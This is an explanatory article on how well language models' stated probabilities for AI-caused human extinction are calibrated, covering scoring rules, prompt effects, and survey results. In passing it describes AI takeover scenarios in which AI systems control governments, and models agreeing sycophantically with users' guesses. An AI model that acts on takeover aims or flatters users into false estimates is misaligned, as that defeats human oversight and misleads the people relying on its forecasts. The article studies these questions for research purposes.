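# Calibration of language models' probability estimates on existential-risk questions

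## What calibration means, and why extinction questions cannot be scored directly

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any future event if asked, including human extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI). A typical answer in late 2026 is 10%, the median across 241 models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). Such probabilities are usually judged by their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, where forecasters learn every day whether it rained.

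To check whether a forecaster's "10%" is a good estimate of the chance of rain, one collects the days on which the forecaster said 10% and counts the wet ones. This test doesn't work for human extinction because nobody can observe repeated extinctions. Whether a model's 10% should be believed therefore depends on other kinds of evidence, and weighing that evidence requires a fairly exact idea of what calibration is and where the ordinary test for it fails.

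### The question and the forms of the answer

Existential-risk questions are about the probability of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Kauk took his question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. It is about how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. People who work on AI call the answer p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains the term as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

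Published figures also differ in their deadlines and conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gathers several from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10% within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50% but gave no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first. One person could consistently hold both Hubinger's view and Irving's, so the difference between their figures does not show that Irving is more pessimistic.

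A usable question therefore fixes a date and a severity threshold, meaning the size of harm that counts as the event. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 did both. Its participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. According to Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *The Extinction Tournament*, "extinction" meant a world population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of the population within five years.

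A model's stated probability is the probability it writes in its answer. It may be a number or a phrase such as "unlikely" or "almost certain". A phrase like this is a verbal probability, and someone has to convert it to a number before applying any of the scores below.

### Calibration, discrimination and three scores

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for a system that answers questions: for every value p between 0 and 1, a share p of the answers with confidence p is correct. The version for events replaces "is correct" with "happens". No finite record can test this exactly, since a forecaster may use any number between 0 and 1 and will use most of them rarely. The usual way round is to sort forecasts into groups of similar size, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compare within each group. The result is the expected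 calibration error (ECE), which *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) computes for events with ten groups:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |oₖ − eₖ|

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ the number in group k, oₖ the fraction of the group's events that happened, and eₖ the group's average stated probability. Zero is a perfect result.

ECE is silent about discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Two older scores cover both. Write pᵢ for the stated probability of event i, and yᵢ for its outcome, 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Then

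Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Log score = −(1/N) Σ ln(probability given to what actually happened)

Lower Brier and log scores are better. The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. A forecaster who gives a 0% probability to an event that then happens gets a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite log penalty.

Both are strictly proper scoring rules. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster can minimise her expected penalty only by stating the distribution she believes. For the Brier score, suppose she believes the chance of an event is 10% and states p. Her expected penalty is 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p², which equals 0.09 + (p − 0.1)² and is smallest only at p = 0.1. If the penalty were instead the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be 0.1 + 0.8p,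 and she would minimise it by stating zero. Waghmare and Ziegel recount that Brier's aim in 1950 was a rule that forecasters could not game by misstating their beliefs.

The mathematics behind these rules does not depend on a language model having beliefs, which is useful because Kauk cautions that model outputs are not beliefs, and it is unclear what "stating what one believes" could mean for a model. Waghmare and Ziegel show that the same property makes these rules suitable for fitting a statistical model to data, because the average penalty is lowest when the model's distribution matches the one that produced the data. A developer can therefore train a model on the Brier score to push its probabilities towards the true frequencies, provided that outcomes exist to train on.

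### Twenty events

Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to ten events, six of which happen, and 20% to ten others, two of which happen. The 20% forecasts match the observed frequency, and the 80% forecasts are off by 0.20. Each group holds half the forecasts, so ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is the average squared error. In the 80% group, the squared error is 0.04 for each of the six events that happened and 0.64 for each of the four that didn't. In the 20% group, it is 0.64 for each of the two that happened and 0.04 for each of the eight that didn't. The total is 4.4, and dividing by twenty gives a Brier score of 0.22.

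Suppose a second forecaster states 40% for all twenty events. Eight of them happened, so her calibration is perfect and her ECE is 0, but her forecasts are useless to anyone who wants to know which events to prepare for. The Brier score does reflect this weakness, and hers is 0.24, worse than the first forecaster's. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a language model can likewise bring its ECE to zero by always stating a confidence equal to its overall accuracy.

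| Stated probabilities | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for ten events, 20% for ten | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| 40% for all twenty | 0 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 60% for ten events, 20% for ten | 0 | 0.20 | 0.59 |

The last row shows the effect of recalibration, which adjusts a forecaster's probabilities using a formula fitted to her past record. Replacing each 80% with 60% removes the miscalibration without changing the discrimination.

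The Brier score splits into parts that make this visible. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the standard formula, which for the first forecaster reads

0.22 = 0.24 − 0.04 + 0.02

The 0.24 is uncertainty, 0.4 × 0.6, which is the score anyone would get by stating the overall frequency every time. The 0.04 is the reward for discrimination, which meteorologists call resolution. The event frequencies in her two groups, 60% and 20%, are each 0.2 from the overall 40%, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. The 0.02 is the penalty for miscalibration, which is half of 0.2 squared because only one of the two groups is off. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives this split from the law of total variance. Outcomes vary both within and between groups of forecasts, and a forecaster earns credit for the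 variation between groups. Siegert calls a forecast useful when its discrimination term exceeds its miscalibration term, as it does here by 0.02.

But twenty events are very few. A forecaster whose 80% was exactly right would still see six or fewer of ten events happen about 12% of the time. Siegert also reports a correction for the bias that small groups introduce, which moves the miscalibration term in this example from 0.02 to slightly below zero. This record is therefore not a good reason to think the forecaster is miscalibrated. We would want hundreds of outcomes before drawing firm conclusions about calibration, and extinction questions have none.

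### What a stated 10% might track

A model's "10%" for extinction from AI may mean that events of that sort happen about one time in ten. Calibration tests this reading, but the reading is hard to apply to extinction because somebody has to decide which events are of that sort. Possible choices include past technologies, extinct species and collapsed states, and they give very different frequencies.

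The number might instead reflect the model's own uncertainty, meaning some feature of its internal computation that varies with how much relevant information it has. A model could have this feature and still be badly wrong about the world, just as a person can be sincerely unsure about something that is settled.

The number might instead reproduce opinion. The models' training text contains expert surveys, essays and interviews full of p(doom) figures, and Kauk thinks the models' answers probably repeat them. In that case, "10%" is a rough summary of what people have written and is about as reliable as their estimates. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training and checking whether its answer stays the same, which would be a good but expensive experiment.

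These possibilities are hard to tell apart on everyday questions, because people record how often ordinary things happen and their opinions follow those frequencies fairly well. A model that only repeats its training text can therefore be well calibrated about rain or elections. For extinction, people have no frequency to check their opinions against, so it matters a good deal which possibility explains the model's estimate.

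Another source of confusion is that much of the research on model calibration measures a model's confidence that its answer is correct. Wang and colleagues have a model solve a problem, write an answer, and then write its probability that the answer is right, which an automatic checker can score immediately. They report heavy overconfidence. In three open models, fewer than 5% of responses gave a confidence below 0.5, and confidence clustered at high values even when the answers were wrong. Overconfidence of this kind does not show that models overstate extinction risk. A model that answers "no" with 99% confidence when asked whether AI will cause extinction by 2100 has in effect given extinction a 1% probability. If that confidence is inflated, the risk estimate is too low.

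A model can also give a confidence level for its probability estimate. Kauk prompted the model for a range that it was 90% confident contained the probability. Such a range may indicate how firm the estimate is, but no outcome could be used to score it directly, because the event happening would not show whether its probability had been 4% or 40%.

### Why the direct test fails

Calibration is a property of many forecasts, but human extinction can happen only once. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. Asking more models does not help, because Kauk's 241 answers are all forecasts of the same event, which will have one outcome. Alexander illustrates this with the tournament's median estimates for extinction from AI by 2100, which were 3% among experts and 0.4% among superforecasters. If humanity survives to 2100, that outcome will favour the superforecasters' estimate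 by a factor of only 0.996/0.97, or about 1.03.

Even that small piece of evidence is decades away. The Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) closes on 2 January 2100. About 1,800 forecasters have answered it, and their combined estimate is 1%. Kauk's question has no deadline, so it can never resolve to "no". Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) observe in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the questions most relevant to policy may take decades to resolve, and that the answers may then be too late to act on. The delay is a bigger problem for language models than for people. Half of the models in Kauk's sample were less than nine months old when he queried them, and a result in 2100 would score software that nobody had run for generations.

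Extinction forecasts can also be scored only if humanity survives, because otherwise nobody is left to record the outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability of extinction is 10% and reports p would normally expect a Brier penalty of 0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9p², which is lowest when she reports her true belief, p = 0.1. But the first term applies only if extinction occurs, when no one can impose it. The remaining term, 0.9p², is lowest at p = 0, so the score is no longer proper and favors reporting 0% over what she believes. A model that answers 0% to every extinction question will therefore have a perfect record for as long as anyone is alive to check it.

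A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, quotes a half-joking remark from Metaculus that the best strategy on extinction questions is to enter the lowest possible probability. Another replies that by 2100 the forecaster will almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus will be gone, or its points will no longer matter to that person, so even a slight concern for accuracy should outweigh the temptation. The second commenter concedes that the temptation may be real for nearer deadlines. That seems right for people, but a developer who trained a model on resolved questions about near-term catastrophe would build in the same bias toward low probabilities without anyone intending it.

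Forecasts of permanent disempowerment cannot be scored directly either. Although there would be survivors, they could never confirm that the loss of power was permanent, and they probably would not be scoring forecasts.

Karger and colleagues propose a substitute, reciprocal scoring, in which teams of proven forecasters predict the median forecast of another such team and learn within days how well they did. The 2022 tournament used a version of it. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the 20% of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts put total extinction risk by 2100 at 0.4%, against 7% for the 20% who predicted worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. This may be because people who understand the arguments on all sides worry less, or because people with middling views find it easier to guess the middle. The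 method is even weaker for language models, because a model trained on published surveys could predict opinion very well without being able to estimate the risk.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Elicitation comes first, meaning the wording, format, settings and number of runs used to obtain an estimate, because a number that changes with the phrasing is not yet worth testing. With a stable procedure, researchers can record what models answer and convert their verbal probabilities into numbers. They can then apply the scores above in full to ordinary forecasting questions with known outcomes, though it is harder to tell how much such a record reveals about very small probabilities. Coherence checks need no outcomes, because they test whether several estimates obey the rules of probability, for instance whether a model rates extinction by 2050 as no more likely than extinction by 2100.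 Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal activations, may show whether the number corresponds to anything inside the model. The final step is to infer skill on the extinction question from skill on questions that resolve. Everything else depends on this inference, and anyone who makes it has to answer Geoffrey Hinton's remark, quoted by Axios, that anybody who puts a probability on such things is "just making a wild guess".

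## How to ask a model for a probability

The probability a model gives for human extinction depends partly on how someone asks. The person asking chooses the event, the form of the answer and the conditions under which the model works. Researchers have measured the effects of many of these choices, mostly on ordinary questions with known answers, and found that they range from undetectable to more than 20 percentage points.

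### Defining the event

The survey question that Kauk put to the models is imprecise in three ways. Because it has no deadline, a disaster in 2040 and one in 2900 count equally. It also combines two outcomes, so an answer of 10% could mean 9% for extinction and 1% for permanent disempowerment, or the reverse. Finally, it is unclear which causes count, for example whether a virus that terrorists design with a chatbot's help would be an AI catastrophe.

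Three rewritten versions fix these points:

1. *Extinction.* What is the probability that the human population falls below 5,000 before 1 January 2101, with AI as the main cause?
2. *Disempowerment.* What is the probability that the human population stays at 5,000 or more until 1 January 2101, but that by then AI systems have controlled the world's major governments and armed forces for at least ten years and no group of humans is able to remove them?
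3. *Catastrophe.* What is the probability that more than 10% of all living people die within some five-year period before 1 January 2101, with AI as the main cause?

Versions 1 and 3 need to state that AI is the main cause if the deaths would not have happened without the actions of AI systems, or without help that AI systems gave to the people responsible. The thresholds of 5,000 and 10% come from the 2022 tournament. Versions 1 and 2 cannot both come true, so adding their probabilities gives a counterpart to the survey question with a deadline. Version 2 uses ten years in place of "permanent", which nobody could verify, and some people will find that too generous or too strict. All three versions include the chance that nobody ever builds dangerous AI. A question about the risk if someone does build it has to state that condition.

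Other text in the prompt may also influence the answer. Kauk's prompt gave the models a list of four possible causes of catastrophe, with examples such as bioterrorism and automated warfare, before they answered. People tend to judge an event more likely after reading about specific ways it could happen, and models may do the same. Kauk used a single prompt, so his data can't show whether the list raised their estimates. Asking about probability and cause in separate conversations would be safer.

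Changing one thing at a time also makes it easier to tell why answers differ. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard University, with a question adapted from the one Kauk used. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered the original. But the organisers had added a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded" and replaced free answers with ranges. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk on AI risk, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the wording.

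### The form of the answer

A probability of 0.5% can also be written as 0.005, 1 in 200, or odds of 199 to 1 against, but some answer scales are too coarse for small probabilities. A scale of whole percentages has no value between 0% and 1%, so it could not record the tournament superforecasters' median of 0.4% for extinction from AI by 2100. Kauk avoided this problem by asking for a number between 0 and 1 with "as many decimal places as you need".

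*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on wording. It tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, comparing each prompt with a plain request for a percentage. The 100 forecasting questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. Most prompts made no significant difference to accuracy. Asking how many of 100 similar cases would end in the event helped most, lowering the Brier score by 0.014 from a typical level of about 0.21, but this improvement was not significant in the main analysis after correcting for the number of prompts. This prompt also has a serious drawback for extinction questions, because a model that answers in whole numbers can't give a probability between 0 and 1%.

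A prompt that superforecasters had written for an earlier benchmark did worse than the plain request, raising the Brier score by 0.023. It had the model state odds, think of related events, revise the odds for each one, and then write a percentage. The odds format can't be singled out as the cause because the prompt also included other steps, though converting odds to a percentage is an obvious place for errors.

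The wording of a prompt can change the forecast considerably. On the same 100 questions, the odds prompt produced an average forecast of 50%, while a prompt that combined historical frequencies with the 100-cases question produced 38.4%. Accuracy scores can barely change in response to shifts like this, especially for small probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 1%, a forecaster who says 4% has overstated it fourfold but raised her expected Brier score by only 0.03 squared, or 0.0009.

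Another difficulty is that models tend to state probabilities in round numbers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to answer questions and state their confidence in each answer. Most of the stated values were multiples of 5 between 80% and 100%, probably in imitation of how people talk about confidence. If a model also gives extinction estimates in multiples of 5, its lowest estimate above zero will normally be 5%.

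Those models are now old, and later ones have shown different patterns on different tasks. Schoenegger and colleagues collected forecasts that clustered around 50%. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked newer models for the probability of statements about everyday scenes. For the first three models he tested, between 25% and 42% of the answers were at most 5% or at least 95%. No single correction could undo all of these patterns. Warning a model about round numbers doesn't seem to help. In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, such a warning made forecasts slightly less accurate, though the difference could be due to chance.

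One proposed remedy is to ask for several candidate answers, each with a probability. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that asking GPT-4 for four candidates instead of one reduced the expected calibration error on a set of science questions and a set about common misconceptions, but increased it on trivia. Xiong and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 had an average error of 0.18 when it listed several guesses and 0.25 when it reasoned step by step to a single one. According to Jhang's review of later work, the candidates' probabilities often add up to more than 100%, and overconfidence remains.

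An extinction question has only two possible answers, so the candidates here have to be different values of the probability itself. Jhang also tested this form, asking for five estimates, each with a weight, and taking the weighted average. Extreme answers became rarer in all 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings. Their share fell from 25% to 14% for OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and from 42% to 5% for the small open model OLMo-2-7B. But the averages also responded less to new evidence, by 2.5 percentage points for gpt-6.1-sol and 13.7 for OLMo-2-7B.

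Fewer extreme answers might be an improvement on everyday questions, but the right answer to an extinction question could well be below 5%. Suppose a model lists candidate probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, with weights of 0.20, 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The weighted average is 2.2%, although the candidate with the most weight is 0.5%. Nearly half of that average comes from the 20% candidate, which has a weight of only 0.05. If the weights are meaningful, the average is the correct summary, but it depends heavily on one small weight that the model may have chosen rather arbitrarily. Anyone who uses this format should publish the candidates as well as the average.

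A model can easily be asked for a range around its probability, but the range is hard to interpret. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to estimate the uncertainty around another model's forecast, using both past outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. Its estimates predicted the size of forecasting errors better than the forecasting model's stated confidence did. A narrow range around an extinction estimate is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is reliable.

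### Settings

Many current models let the user choose how long they reason before answering. In Kauk's survey, switching reasoning off or raising it to the maximum hardly changed the estimates compared with a medium setting, and neither difference was significant. But the upper end of the 90% range was 1.5 percentage points lower without reasoning and 2.7 points higher at the maximum. Jhang describes a 2026 study of everyday probability judgements in which Kamath and colleagues also found no significant difference between long and short reasoning.

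Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each successive word. Kamath and colleagues found that changing it had limited effect. Schoenegger and colleagues set it to zero to reduce variation between runs. That is sensible for comparing prompts, but for a single extinction estimate it hides how much the answer would otherwise vary. It seems better to keep the default temperature and repeat the question. Kauk did this, and reliability rose from 0.54 for one run to 0.85 for the average of five, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

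Asking a model the same question several times can also help indicate whether its answer is right. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question five times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. A correct answer received higher confidence than an incorrect one about 73% of the time, compared with 56% when the model stated its confidence in a single answer (chance is 50%). This method works when errors vary between attempts, but it would not reveal an error that the model makes every time, such as repeating a mistaken expert consensus.

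Giving a model a persona seems to make little difference to its accuracy. In tests by Schoenegger and colleagues, telling a model that it was a superforecaster changed the Brier score by 0.001 or 0.002. A persona might have a larger effect on existential-risk questions, but for a bad reason. Superforecasters and experts have published very different estimates of these risks, and a model could move towards the estimates of whichever group it is told it belongs to.

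Web access creates a similar problem. A search about next month's election may turn up useful news, but a search about human extinction will mostly turn up other people's estimates. Kauk gave the models no web access and excluded five that always search before answering. Someone who wants to know what a model concludes after reading the current literature can reasonably turn search on, but should report those answers separately.

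### Hints, opinions and hearsay

Earlier messages in a conversation can influence a model's estimate through anchoring, in which the estimate shifts toward a number the model has just received, and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A user who writes "I think it's about 50%, what do you think?" risks both.

Xiong and colleagues added hints such as "I think the answer might be ..." to some of their repeated questions, expecting an uncertain model to change its answer more readily. The questions tested facts and reasoning, and the hints suggested wrong answers. Answers that stayed the same through five such hints were more likely to be correct. If uncertain answers are the easiest to change, estimates of extinction risk should change very easily, since a model has no established fact to rely on.

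The source of a hint may also matter. Jhang cites a study in which models deferred more to an earlier answer when it was labeled as a human expert's. He cites another in which models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals or social media, but reversed this preference when the less credible source's claim was repeated. Quoting a well-known researcher's p(doom) in the prompt is therefore a bad idea unless the aim is to measure its effect.

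Yet models can be more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open models an exam question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. When it appeared as the model's reply, confidence was on average 18 points higher on a percentage scale and about 27 points higher on a verbal scale. So if a model has just said 10% and the user asks whether it is sure, a confident "yes" is very weak evidence that the estimate is right. A second opinion should come from a new conversation that does not contain the first answer.

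Schoenegger and colleagues also tried warning models about anchoring, but accuracy did not change. They had not deliberately included any anchors, so their result does not show whether a warning would protect against one.

A researcher can easily measure how much a user's guess shifts the model's answer by asking the extinction question many times after the user guesses 1%, and many times after the user guesses 50%. The size of the effect is the difference between the two median answers divided by the difference between the guesses. If the medians are 8% and 18%, the result is 10/49, or about 0.2. A result of 0 would mean that the guesses had no effect, and 1 would mean that the model copied them.

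Users also put background evidence into prompts, and Jhang's main experiment measured how the presentation of evidence affects a model's probabilities. He took 240 pairs from an existing dataset, each consisting of a scene and a statement about it. For each pair, he chose two additional sentences that people had written, one to make the statement more likely and one to make it less likely. In his example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

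Each model gave probabilities with and without the extra sentence, in separate conversations. The sentence followed either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Two of the 15 configurations received all 240 pairs and the rest received 120.

When the extra sentence was presented as fact, estimates from all 15 configurations moved in the expected direction, by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. Presenting it as hearsay reduced the average movement in 13 of them by 2.0 to 8.9 points. For gpt-6.1-sol, the average fell from 25.3 points to 19.9. Hearsay also increased the share of answers that moved the wrong way, from 9.2% to 11.7% for the same model, so giving the evidence less weight does not fully explain the smaller average movement.

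Some discounting of hearsay is reasonable, and the dataset doesn't specify how large the discount should be, so the experiment can't show that these models over- or under-reacted. An unplanned comparison is more worrying for risk estimates. In gpt-6.1-sol, presenting evidence as hearsay weakened evidence against a statement much more than evidence for it. Unfavourable evidence moved the probability by 24.7 points when presented as fact and 16.5 when presented as hearsay, while favourable evidence moved it by 25.9 and 23.3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed the same pattern, but OLMo-2-7B showed the opposite. If the pattern held for questions about extinction, second-hand arguments for danger would keep more of their force than second-hand reassurance, and rewording the question to be about survival would reverse the bias. The simplest precaution is to leave evidence out of the prompt. If evidence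 has to be included, all of it should be introduced in the same way.

### Recognising a bad answer

Refusals are the easiest failure to see. In the first experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, refusal rates ranged from 0.8% for Llama 3.1 405B to 4.3% for GPT-4o. One prompt, which told models to abstain if they could not make a forecast, produced 38% of all refusals. The other failures look like normal answers and can be detected only by comparing several replies.

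| Failure | How it appears | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The reply contains no probability | Count it as missing, never as 0%, and report how often it happens |
| Copied anchor | The answer equals or moves towards a number from earlier in the conversation | Ask again in a new conversation without the number |
| Default round number | The model gives 5%, 10% or 50% to questions that should have different answers | Change the deadline or severity threshold and see whether the answer changes |
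| Shift under paraphrase | Wordings with the same meaning differ by more than repeated runs of one wording | Report the range across wordings |

Paraphrasing a question needs care because a small change in wording can change the event it describes. "Wipes out humanity" and "kills almost everyone" sound similar, but hundreds of millions of people could survive the second.

### A protocol

The following procedure takes 180 calls per model and covers all of these failures.

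1. Write two paraphrases of each of the three dated questions, keeping every date and threshold. This makes nine wordings in all.
2. Ask for one probability between 0 and 1 with as many decimal places as necessary. Decide in advance how to read a reply that contains several numbers.
3. Decide also how much variation is too much. A factor of two between the medians for different wordings is a reasonable limit, though an arbitrary one.
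4. Start a new conversation for every call, with no persona, web access or background evidence. Record the exact model version, date, temperature and reasoning level.
5. Run each of the nine wordings ten times.
6. Take the original wording of each question and run it ten more times with answers in the form "1 in N", ten times after a user's guess of 1%, and ten times after a guess of 50%.
7. For each question, report the median and range of the step 5 answers, the number of refusals, the share of answers that are multiples of 5%, and the effect of the two guesses. Publish all the replies. If the wordings or the two answer formats differ by more than the limit from step 3, give the range of medians instead of a single estimate.

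## What models answer about catastrophe from AI

Two projects from late 2026 provide most of the evidence about what current models answer. Kauk obtained a median of 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no deadline. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard on which four leading models put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI at 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The two projects asked about different events with different deadlines, so the twentyfold gap between 10% and 0.47% may not mean that their models disagree.

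### Kauk's survey

Kauk reached the models through OpenRouter, a platform that offers models from many developers. From its catalogue he removed duplicates, specialised systems such as coding and image models, and a few models that never gave a valid answer. This left 241 general-purpose models from 33 developers, 17 of them American, 13 Chinese and three based elsewhere. The oldest model was released in May 2023 and the newest two days before the survey, which started on 6 November 2026. The survey took 3,330 calls and cost about $35. About 97% of the calls produced a valid answer, and most of the failures were technical, so refusals can't have affected the results much.

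For his main results, Kauk generally used each model's average over five runs at its default reasoning setting. He compared these averages with the answers 1,321 AI researchers gave to the same question in the 2023 survey.

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

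The models' median estimate is twice the researchers', so the models rate the risk higher than a typical researcher does. Their mean is well below the researchers' mean, because a minority of researchers gave very high figures, which raise the mean but hardly affect the median.

The difference in spread between models and researchers is more robust. Each researcher answered once, while each model's figure is an average of five answers, which removes some of the variation. Without the averaging, the models' standard deviation would be roughly 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'. Even so, the middle 90% of the models' estimates runs from 3.5% to 15.8%, and a government might spend quite different amounts on prevention at those two probabilities.

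### How much a single answer varies

Kauk's measure of reliability, an intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models and settings. The rest is variation between runs of the same model at the same setting. For single answers the measure is 0.54, so nearly half of the variation is noise. Averaging k runs cancels some of it, and a standard formula gives the reliability of the average:

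Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

For five runs this is 5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54), or 0.85. Ten runs would bring it to about 0.92.

These figures and the standard deviation of 4.6 points imply that one model's answers typically vary by about 4 points from run to run. A model that averages 10% could easily answer 6% one time and 14% another, so a single reply is a poor basis for saying that one company's model is more pessimistic than another's.

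High reliability doesn't show that the models' estimates are accurate. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable. Reliability also depends on how much the models differ from one another, so it will fall if future models agree more closely, even if each one is as consistent as before.

### Which models give higher estimates

More expensive models rated the risk higher. In Kauk's regression, which controlled for other features of the models, a tenfold increase in price multiplied the estimated odds of catastrophe by 1.29. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) to 13.2% at $16.

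Kauk treats price as a rough proxy for capability, which would mean that more capable models give higher risk estimates. His results on release dates fit this reading less well. At a given price, newer models are usually more capable, so their estimates should also be higher, but they showed no clear increase (odds ratio 1.06 per year, 95% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.22). The interval is consistent with a modest rise, so capability may still be the explanation, but price could also reflect something else, such as the kind of training that developers give their most expensive models.

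Newer models agreed more closely with each other. Kauk split the sample at the median release date, 5 March 2026, and found a standard deviation of 5.5 points among the older models and 3.4 among the newer ones. Individually, the newer models stated more uncertainty, since the upper ends of their 90% ranges were higher while the lower ends did not differ clearly. Kauk suggests that the newer models may have a better grasp of what AI systems can do, and that their developers may also use more of the same training text and similar methods. He cannot separate these explanations with his data.

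Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, about 12% where a comparable American model would give 10%. The evidence for this difference is weak, because a joint test of all three regional groups was not significant by the usual standard (P = 0.069). A model's context length and whether its weights were public made no detectable difference.

Kauk found that longer reasoning widens the range but hardly moves the estimate. He also checked this using the amount of reasoning text each model produced instead of the reasoning setting. A tenfold increase in text raised the odds at the upper end of the range by 4% and lowered those at the lower end by 7%, with no significant effect on the estimate. This may be because models start from a number picked up in training and use the extra reasoning to find ways it could be wrong. Longer reasoning may also turn up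 arguments on both sides that roughly cancel.

### The cause that models name

Kauk also had the models choose the most likely primary cause from four options listed in random order. They chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers, and 221 of the 241 models did so in most of their runs. Competitive pressure to deploy unsafe systems accounted for 10% of answers, accidents within organisations for 1%, and deliberate misuse for close to zero.

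The wording probably contributed to this result. The outcome in the question includes permanent disempowerment of humanity, which nearly describes losing control over AI. It is much harder to see how a terrorist attack or a laboratory accident would permanently disempower humanity. The options also overlap, since a race between companies could lead somebody to build an AI system nobody can control. Kauk acknowledged in the prompt that the causes interact but required a single choice.

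The 88% applies only to cases in which humanity is already extinct or disempowered. A model could rate an AI-assisted bioterrorist attack as more likely than a loss of control and, without contradiction, still choose loss of control here because it expects some people to survive the attack. These answers therefore can't be used to tell which AI dangers are most likely overall.

Kauk acknowledges that the study used only one English prompt, default sampling settings and one interface, and that the models' training text may have included the question and its published answers. The single prompt is the most important limit, because on ordinary forecasting questions, changing the prompt has shifted a model's average forecast by more than 11 points, which is larger than the 10% that Kauk reports. His figure precisely measures how models answer this one prompt, but the effect of rewording it is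 unknown.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, launched its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) on 11 September 2026. AIRO uses an ensemble of the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure of AI performance, with at most one per family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic.

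The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports forecasts that language models make every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the unweighted median, which for four models is normally the average of the middle two.

Here a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The models forecast the probability of one by deadlines from six months ahead to 2100, both from any cause and with AI as the proximate cause. AI-assisted disempowerment of humanity is a separate question. The medians on 10 September 2026 were as follows.

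| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

Taken at face value, these medians put almost none of the risk before 2031. About 5.5 percentage points fall in the twenty years from 2031 to 2050 and another 6.3 in the next fifty, so the average annual risk is highest in the 2030s and 2040s and then drops by more than half.

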